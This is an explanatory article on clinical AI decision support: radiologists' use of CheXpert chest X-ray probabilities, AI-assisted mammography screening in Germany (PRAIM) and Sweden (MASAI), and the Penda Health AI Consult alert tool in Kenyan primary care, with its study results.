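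The AI was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each finding from the image alone. Radiologists usually also have the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. In the experiment, radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the history added, or with both added.

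Most of the radiologists (159) read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read X-rays from 60 patients in all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before reading the same X-ray again. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Before starting, all the radiologists learned how well the AI had performed in earlier research and saw 50 examples of its output. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

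The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York. Each specialist gave a probability that a finding was present, and it counted as present if their average was above 50%.

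### AI help changed the answers but did not improve them

The AI had an AUC of 0.85 (guessing would give 0.5), which was better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's own reached 0.88, so each probability contained some information that the other lacked.

The radiologists did not achieve this gain themselves. The table shows how far their stated probabilities were from the AI's probability and from the reference answer (coded 0 or 1). A negative change means they moved closer.

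| | Distance from the AI | Distance from the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 0.212 | 0.226 |
| Change from adding the AI's probabilities | −0.040 | +0.003 |
| Change from adding clinical history | −0.001 | −0.009 |

On average, seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists 18.3% closer to the AI but no closer to the reference answer. Their distance from the reference answer changed by +0.003 (95% interval about −0.005 to +0.011), which rules out all but a small improvement. Clinical history reduced that distance by 4.0%, which was statistically significant. The AI made readings about 4% slower.

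On average, the gains and losses from seeing the AI's probabilities nearly cancelled out. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, seeing it brought radiologists closer to the reference. When the AI was uncertain, with a probability in the middle of the range, seeing it made them less accurate. Too few cases had probabilities above 80% to show whether seeing a high probability helps.

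Seeing the AI's probabilities also helped on cases where the radiologists had been unsure without them, and did harm where they had been confident that a finding was absent. This seems to support using low stated confidence to trigger a review, but some of the pattern may be due to chance. A radiologist who gives 50% on one reading may well give a more accurate answer on a second reading without any help, and one who correctly gives 2% has almost no room to improve. The results grouped by the AI's probability don't have this problem, because the AI's answer for an X-ray is fixed.

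Distance from the reference answer is also a less reliable measure than the Brier score, because it can reward exaggeration. Someone who believes that a finding has a 20% chance of being present has an expected distance of 0.32 if she answers 20%, but only 0.20 if she answers 0%. A correct revision from 5% to 20% can therefore look like a loss of accuracy. This probably doesn't explain the harm from unsure AI predictions, because radiologists who saw those predictions also made more wrong decisions about treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues simulated a reader who correctly combined her own judgement with the AI prediction, and that reader improved substantially on the same measure.

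### A correct update and two mistakes

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is simplest when probabilities are written as odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how often that evidence appears when the finding is present divided by how often it appears when the finding is absent.

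Suppose a fifth of all patients have a certain finding. A radiologist looks at an ambiguous X-ray and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI gives 40%. To update correctly, she needs to know how often the AI gives 40% to patients whose X-rays look like this to her, both when they have the finding and when they don't. Of 200 such patients, 100 have the finding and 100 don't. Suppose the AI gives 40% to 10 of those who have it and to 30 of those who don't, because it usually gives well over 40% when an X-ray looks this suspicious and the finding is present. Only 10 of these 40 patients have the finding, so her correct probability is 25%. The likelihood ratio is 10/100 divided by 30/100, or one third.

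A radiologist could go wrong by treating the AI's answer as independent of her own. Suppose 20% of all patients have the finding, and for one patient she says 50% and the AI says 40%. Going from 20% to 40% changes the odds from 1:4 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2.67. If she applies that ratio to her own 50%, she ends up at 73%. She has counted the same evidence twice, because the suspicious shadow that led her to say 50% also raised the AI's answer to 40%.

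She could also give the AI too little weight. The study's model allows for both mistakes:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log(\text{likelihood ratio}) + d\,\log\frac{h}{1-h}$$

Here *h* is the radiologist's probability without the AI and *p* is her probability after seeing it. In a correct update, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio is the one for X-rays that look like this one to her. If *b* is smaller than *d*, she underweights the AI compared with her own judgement.

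The version of the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. It used the likelihood ratio for all patients, as if the AI's answer were independent of the radiologists' own. The next table applies this *b* to the example, where *d* makes no difference because the logarithm of 1-to-1 odds is zero.

| How she updates | Her odds are multiplied by | New probability |
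|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.33 | 25% |
| Underweights the AI | 0.75 | 43% |
| Treats the AI as independent | 2.67 | 73% |
| Makes both mistakes | 1.29 | 56% |

If the radiologist's only mistake is underweighting the AI, she moves in the right direction but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this can't make her decisions worse than they would be without the AI, as long as she gives her own judgement its full weight. Treating the AI as independent can make them worse. In the example, a radiologist who makes both mistakes moves from 50% to 56% when she should have moved to 25%, so she would have been closer without the AI.

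The radiologists' actual answers show the same error. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, those who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who didn't, although correct updating would have lowered their probabilities.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. Agarwal and colleagues also fitted the model after recalibrating the radiologists' own probabilities to match how often findings were present. The version that treats the AI as independent still fitted best, but the weight on the AI (*b*) became 0.60 and the weight on the radiologists' own judgement (*d*) became 0.64. The radiologists therefore discounted the AI hardly more than their own judgement, so the apparent underweighting may partly reflect how they used the probability scale.

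### Giving a case to the AI or to the radiologist

If people combine the two sources badly, it may be better not to show them the AI's answer. Agarwal and colleagues considered a system that looks at the AI's probability for each case and then chooses between the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's answer. It picks the option with the lowest total cost:

$$\text{cost} = m \times \text{expected errors} + \text{cost of the radiologist's time}$$

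Here *m* is the dollar cost of missing a finding. The unit of error is one missed finding, and a false alarm counts as about half a unit, the typical value implied by the radiologists' follow-up decisions. A radiologist's reading costs $10, with or without the AI, and the AI is free.

The following error rates are invented, but they follow the pattern in the experiment. A missed finding costs $1,000.

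| | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist who sees the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident that the finding is absent: errors per 100 cases | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Cost per case | $30 | $70 | $60 |
| AI unsure: errors per 100 cases | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Cost per case | $200 | $150 | $170 |

The AI's high-confidence predictions help radiologists, but using the AI alone on those cases is cheaper and more accurate. Radiologists do better without seeing the AI's prediction when its confidence is low. In this example, paying a radiologist $10 to read a low-confidence case is worthwhile if a missed finding costs more than about $167.

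In the real data for airspace opacity, the cheapest policy gave almost every case to the AI if a miss cost less than $100. If a miss cost enough, that policy used radiologists in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. The most accurate policy made fewer errors than having a radiologist read everything unaided, and saved $4.90 of a radiologist's time per case. If radiologists adjusted their judgements correctly after seeing the AI's answer, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees it. The argument for having radiologists and the AI work separately therefore depends on radiologists' mistakes in using the AI's answers, which training might reduce. The experiment didn't test training, and participants never learned which of their answers were right.

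The estimated saving is probably too high for ordinary practice, because the calculation treats each finding separately and a radiologist usually checks an X-ray for many things at once. If the hospital relies on the AI for airspace opacity but a person still has to look for fractures and an enlarged heart, it saves little of the $10.

### Which cases to flag

These results suggest sending radiologists the cases on which the AI is unsure, without showing them its probability. Like SAGE's untested filter, this approach applies a predicted-error trigger to the machine. It also keeps the radiologist's judgement independent, as in the confirmation tree.

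Where rules require a radiologist to read every X-ray, the system could show the AI's prediction only when it gives a finding a very low probability, the range in which seeing the prediction helped radiologists. If the system instead flagged every large disagreement, a radiologist who gave a finding 5% when the AI gave it 45% would be shown the kind of uncertain prediction that made radiologists less accurate. The same 40-point gap would be a better reason to show her the AI's prediction if she gave 45% and the AI gave 5%. The experiment provides little evidence about flagging findings that the AI rates as very likely, as German breast screening has done on live mammograms.

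All of this requires an AI that is more accurate when it is more confident. CheXpert was more accurate than the radiologists when it was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate than them when it was unsure. The brain tumour model in the study by Ruffle and colleagues gave its maximum confidence on every error, so a rule that left confident cases to the AI would have sent none of those errors to a radiologist. A hospital would need to check how confidence relates to accuracy on its own cases before using the AI's confidence to decide which cases radiologists read.

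### Who gained from the AI

Even if AI help does nothing on average, a hospital could benefit by giving it only to the radiologists who gain from it. On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, but identifying them in advance is difficult.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for traits that predict which radiologists benefit from AI, using data on 140 of the participants and 15 findings. The AI's effect ranged from reducing a radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 100. These differences are sizeable, since the radiologists' average errors without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest radiology, nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit.

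Radiologists' accuracy without the AI also did not reliably predict how much they gained from it. A simple analysis suggests that weaker radiologists gain most, but largely because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of unaided readings will look unskilled, and will also seem to improve when she reads the same cases again with the AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the strong link disappeared. An organisation that wants to know whether its weakest forecasters benefit most from AI should likewise measure skill and improvement on separate sets of questions. The accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered more, and wrong predictions made radiologists' answers worse.

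Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists. He counted a probability above 50% as a "yes" and measured calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy, again using separate patients to measure these traits. Radiologists gained more from the AI if they were less accurate than others who were equally well calibrated, or better calibrated than others who were equally accurate. Accuracy one standard deviation lower went with about 0.7 percentage points of extra improvement, and calibration one standard deviation better went with about 0.5 points.

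These differences are large compared with the average improvement, from 90.09% accuracy without the AI to 90.61% with it. That small rise doesn't contradict the main study, which measured probabilities on two findings instead of yes-or-no answers on 15. The calibration result was no longer statistically significant when Martin used expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy within groups of similar answers. The result is a reason to test whether calibration training helps people use advice, but it is too weak to justify using calibration to decide which radiologists should see the AI's answers.

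### The reference answers and everyday use

The AI's measured performance depends on the choice of reference answers. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists' answers with the average unaided judgement of the other participants, the AI fell from the 78th percentile of radiologists to between the 43rd and 48th. By these standards, AI help also made radiologists slightly worse on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, because a standard built from unaided readings favours unaided readers. When the reference was the specialists' average probability, not rounded to 0 or 1, AI help gave a small improvement, about 3% of the baseline distance. None of the alternatives showed a large average gain from AI help, so the lack of a large gain is a much firmer finding than the AI's exact rank.

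CheXpert is now an old tool. With a more accurate AI, radiologists would lose more accuracy by underweighting its answers, and the case for letting it decide alone would be stronger. An AI that could also read the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to generative AI, which can explain its answers and respond to questions.

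The participants read old cases with no patient waiting, but this doesn't seem to have made them careless. They were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the same X-rays, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

However, these radiologists had little time to get used to the AI, and longer use may change how people respond. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans in a US hospital system that introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI detected, but by the second year only 12%. Some still rejected half after years of use, while others accepted nearly all.

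Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no independent record of which patients really had clots. Patient death rates hardly changed after the AI arrived, but they depend on many things besides how a scan is read. The mistakes in the X-ray experiment might shrink with practice if the radiologists were learning. But if they had stopped checking, a hospital could see fewer disagreements while missing more of the AI's errors.

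## An AI check on negative readings in German breast screening

German breast screening provides evidence from routine practice on alerting radiologists to findings that an AI rates as very likely. Such findings were too rare to study in the chest X-ray experiment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites of the national programme between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used software from the Berlin company Vara, where some of the researchers worked.

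The German programme screens women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If both call it normal, she waits two years for her next screening. Between 2011 and 2016, the programme found only about 70% of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

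### Normal tags and the safety net

Vara's software has two functions. The first puts a "normal" tag on scans that are very unlikely to show cancer, and radiologists can see the tag in their work list before they open the scan. They still read these scans, but spend a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for scans with no AI rating.

The second function, the safety net, raises an alert only if a radiologist calls a scan normal and the software rates it highly suspicious.

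Vara used past German mammograms to set the thresholds so that about 60% of scans would be tagged normal and about 1.5% would count as highly suspicious. The software shows no assessment for the rest. That seems wise, since uncertain AI predictions made radiologists less accurate in the X-ray experiment.

Suppose the software rates a scan highly suspicious. The radiologist can't see this rating when she opens the scan, and she calls it normal. An alert then appears with the suspicious area marked, and she must keep or change her reading. If she changes it, the scan goes to a consensus conference, which may still decide against a recall. If she keeps it and the second radiologist also calls the scan normal, the woman is not recalled.

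The radiologist makes her first reading almost independently, but she can see that the scan has no normal tag. In the AI group, 99% of the cancers that radiologists found were on scans without one.

### About 11 alerts for each cancer

The table follows the safety net through the 260,739 screenings in the AI group.

| Stage | Scans | Share of the previous stage | Number per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
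| Software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | | 19.4 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw an alert | 2,233 | 56% | 10.9 |
| Radiologist changed the reading | 1,077 | 48% | 5.3 |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% | 2.7 |
| Further tests found cancer | 204 | 38% | 1 |

Radiologists therefore saw about 11 alerts for each cancer found. Highly suspicious scans took a median of 99 seconds to read, so 11 would take about 18 minutes, not counting consensus conferences and further tests. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

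In the live NHS test described earlier, senior readers found one cancer for every 122 extra reviews. The AI in that test flagged 12.4% of cases, whereas Vara's alerts appeared on 0.9% of scans. The tests differ in other ways, but Vara's stricter threshold probably explains much of the gap.

Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the safety net. This is probably too strong. According to PRAIM's data description, an alert counts as accepted if any of up to three readers changed their reading. Another reader may already have called the same scan suspicious, which would have sent it to a consensus conference anyway. The safety net therefore led to at most 204 extra cancer detections, with at least 11 alerts per extra cancer.

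### Detection with and without the software

Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each scan whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual software, so the trial was not randomised, and the normal tags influenced their choice. Some read all the normal-tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that made it easier to share their markings at consensus conferences. As a result, 59% of scans in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53% in the comparison group. Scans without the tag were more likely to show cancer, and the comparison group had a higher proportion of them, which made the software look less useful than it was.

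The researchers had not expected this, and changed their analysis plan to correct for it. They estimated the chance *e* that a scan would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. They then gave each scan a weight:

$$w_{\text{AI}} = 1 - e, \qquad w_{\text{no AI}} = e$$

Suppose two radiologists read 100 scans tagged normal together, 90 with the software and 10 without. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the 10 a weight of 0.9, so each set has a total weight of 9. If a pair always used the software, their scans would get no weight, because there would be no scans read without it for comparison. The adjusted results therefore mostly describe radiologists who read some scans with the software and some without.

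| | With AI, unadjusted | Without AI, unadjusted | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with the software (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), or about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Recalls were 2.5% lower, which was not statistically significant. The 204 safety-net cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the safety net could account for most of the extra detection.

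The recall result depends heavily on the adjustment, since the unadjusted recall rate was higher with the software. Presumably the radiologists who used it most recalled many women anyway. The researchers tried several other adjustments, and detection stayed 17% to 19% higher with the software. They also tested their method on a sham intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. The interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this test could have missed a moderate bias.

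The main adjustment may leave some bias because it treats all scans without a normal tag alike. The software rated 3.7% of these scans highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the comparison group. The AI group may therefore have had slightly more cancers to find, unless this gap also comes from differences between radiologists.

### The randomised trial in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) avoids this problem because a computer randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to be read with or without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan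 that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

MASAI's AI therefore sets the number of readers for a scan before anyone has read it, instead of checking a finished reading. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they were supposed to reveal the AI's marks on the image only at the end of their reading. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial tested these parts together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

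| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%). Recalls rose by 83 and detected cancers by 76, so there were only about seven more false alarms.

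The last row of the table counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one. They include cancers that radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

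ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an established reduction, which goes further than the trial does. The researchers themselves say the trial was not large enough to show superiority on this measure, in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging but also uncertain.

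Even so, MASAI is much stronger evidence than PRAIM that AI can reduce radiologists' work without more cancers being missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI in screening. In November 2026, Britain began what Euronews' *Großbritannien startet größte KI-Studie zur schnelleren Brustkrebs-Früherkennung* (2026) calls the largest study of AI for detecting breast cancer earlier.

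### Whether the extra cancers needed finding

Radiologists in MASAI's AI group found 76 more cancers at screening but had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have made treatment easier. Others might never have caused any harm. Finding these is overdiagnosis, and the women may go through surgery or other treatment they didn't need.

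Overdiagnosis can also make a screening programme look more accurate. Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. They calculate it as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

Without AI, sensitivity is 262/(262 + 93), or 73.8%. The AI group had 65 more cancers in total. If those 65 would not have appeared within two years, adding them to the 262 raises sensitivity to 77.9%, even with no interval cancers prevented. More than half of the reported improvement could therefore come from cancers that were not urgent or not dangerous.

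The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which may never become invasive. With the software, the adjusted rate of DCIS in PRAIM rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which was not statistically significant. Detection of the most aggressive grade of invasive cancer was lower with the software, but this was one of many subgroup comparisons and may be due to chance.

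MASAI's results are more reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and about half of the 23 extra in situ cancers were high-grade, with no increase in the lowest grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, describes the many small invasive cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but a small cancer that has not spread might never have spread. A better test is whether women in the AI group have fewer cancers at their next screening, as they should if the AI mainly led to earlier diagnosis.

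Estimates of overdiagnosis in ordinary screening differ widely. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports an estimate of 3.7% of the cancers found at screening, while AuntMinnie's *Cochrane group again takes aim at breast screening* (2017) reports about a third. At these rates, 8 or 68 of the women with PRAIM's 204 safety-net cancers would have been overdiagnosed, and there would have been between 11 and 16 alerts for each cancer that was not overdiagnosed. The overdiagnosis rate may be higher among safety-net cancers than in ordinary screening, because 30% of them were DCIS, compared with 17% of the cancers in PRAIM's comparison group.

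### Cancers on scans marked as normal

In PRAIM's AI group, 154,891 scans had a normal tag. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women with these scans and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans, radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the comparison group, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher. A German medical guideline quoted in DocCheck's *Was ist besser als zwei Ärzte* concludes that replacing some human readings with AI could reduce radiologists' workload with results at least as good.

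Radiologists might have found more than these 20 cancers if they had not seen the normal tag. In the comparison group, they found 25 cancers on 107,164 scans that the software had rated normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. Radiologists may over-rely on the normal tag and look less carefully, but chance or differences between radiologists could also explain a gap this small.

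Neither figure includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. PRAIM's published results also don't show how many of the 1,156 women whose radiologists rejected an alert turned out to have cancer. Rejecting an alert may have spared a healthy woman a recall or left a cancer untreated, and only follow-up over two or three years can show which was more common.

Even a perfect check of the mammogram would leave many interval cancers undetected. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists reread the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in only 37. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system detected 25% of interval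 cancers on past NHS mammograms.

A different test may help more than a second look at the same image. In the trial described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, AI selected the 6.9% of women with negative mammograms who had the highest risk scores. Those who agreed to take part were randomly assigned to have an MRI scan or not. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that women who had the MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure".

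## An error alert for clinicians in Kenyan primary care

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult to check the work of its primary care clinicians. Most of its users are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and a one-year internship. Mammography software looks for one disease in one kind of image, but AI Consult has to deal with everything from coughs to chest pain, and it relies almost entirely on the notes clinicians type.

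### One consultation with AI Consult

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the software. With the first, from early 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The second, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background at every visit, whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on. It sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines and examples of what should get each colour.

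The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can click or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still decides what to do.

In one case, a mother brought in a two-year-old who had vomited four times. The clinician noted an inflamed throat, ordered a blood count and a test for streptococcus bacteria, and diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis. The blood count also showed anaemia, with a haemoglobin level of 9.9 g/dL and unusually small red cells, but the diagnosis did not mention it. A red alert flagged the anaemia and suggested looking for a cause such as iron deficiency. The clinician then added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

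The alert flagged a problem that might otherwise have gone untreated. But it left out the negative streptococcus test, which counts against bacterial tonsillitis, and that diagnosis stayed in the record.

AI Consult alerts clinicians when it predicts an error. The model receives the clinician's answer before responding, so its judgement is not independent, and it has no information beyond what the clinician has typed. Penda first tried running the check when patients left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back.

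### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other clinicians, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. The analysis covered 39,849 visits, with 57 clinicians who had the tool and 49 who didn't. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

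OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to read notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The physicians scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, from March onwards. Its error rates are approximations calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

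| | Errors per 100 visits, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28 | 19 | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | 35 | 31 | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35 | 29 | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57 | 50 | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The raters judged the whole treatment plan, including advice to the patient and follow-up, so a treatment error was not necessarily a wrong drug. When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.29 (0 is the agreement expected by chance). This disagreement makes the results noisier but does not favour either group.

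A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. A clinician who asks the same questions but records more of the answers will get a better score for history-taking without treating anyone differently. The raters also found a fall in inappropriate prescriptions, and longer notes are a less convincing explanation for that.

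When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this figure may be larger because a language model also wrote the alerts, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly.

### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

The tool made little difference in its first month. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower and diagnostic errors 6.4% lower than in the comparison group, but neither difference was statistically significant. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last response on at least one part of the visit was red. At first this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts resolved hardly more problems than those who could not.

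In March, Penda began coaching clinicians and appointed colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool. It also showed clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it, and the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors grew to the figures in the table.

Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also fixed slow responses and adjusted oversensitive alerts during February. And clinicians under pressure to clear red alerts can clear some just by typing more.

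Treatment errors were most common after red responses and least common after green. The physicians found them in 68% of visits whose final treatment response was red, 54% of those with yellow and even 34% of those with green. The colours did not distinguish good from bad choices of tests, where error rates were 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green.

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which at least one part of the record was initially rated red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% without it. The clinicians may have been making fewer mistakes, or they may have learned what to write in the notes to avoid red alerts. Those who left the most alerts unresolved began to trigger more red alerts again towards the end of the study.

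The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and some clinicians complained about the number of alerts. One kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* is therefore too generous in praising the tool for reducing errors "without workflow disruption". Alerts from the German safety net were much rarer, so radiologists had less reason to tire of them.

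### Harm and ignored alerts

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the first study, seven from the group with the tool and five from the group without it. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

In three of the five cases without the tool, the silent software had produced red alerts that might have prevented the lapse. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. In three of the seven cases with the tool, clinicians had missed or ignored alerts that could have helped. One of these patients, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, also died. The alerts had recommended rechecking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

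These cases are weaker evidence for the tool than they seem, because about 40% of all visits without the tool ended with an unresolved red alert. About two of any five such visits would therefore have had one anyway. The stronger evidence is that the alerts in these cases concerned the problem that harmed the patient.

The tool can also give bad advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had used the earlier, button-operated version. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians followed it at least partly in 67 of these (58%). By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of beneficial advice. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result of the harmful advice.

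The clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice over good can be explained by the kind of errors the model made. When the researchers rechecked the 37 cases that reviewers had called major safety concerns, they found that in most of them the model had failed to object to something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians who changed nothing counted as following such advice, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan.

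### The randomised trial

The first study did not establish whether the tool helped patients recover. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

A larger effort to measure outcomes began on 22 April 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients, analysed 9,347, and published the results as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

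The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
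|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients hospitalised or dead | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

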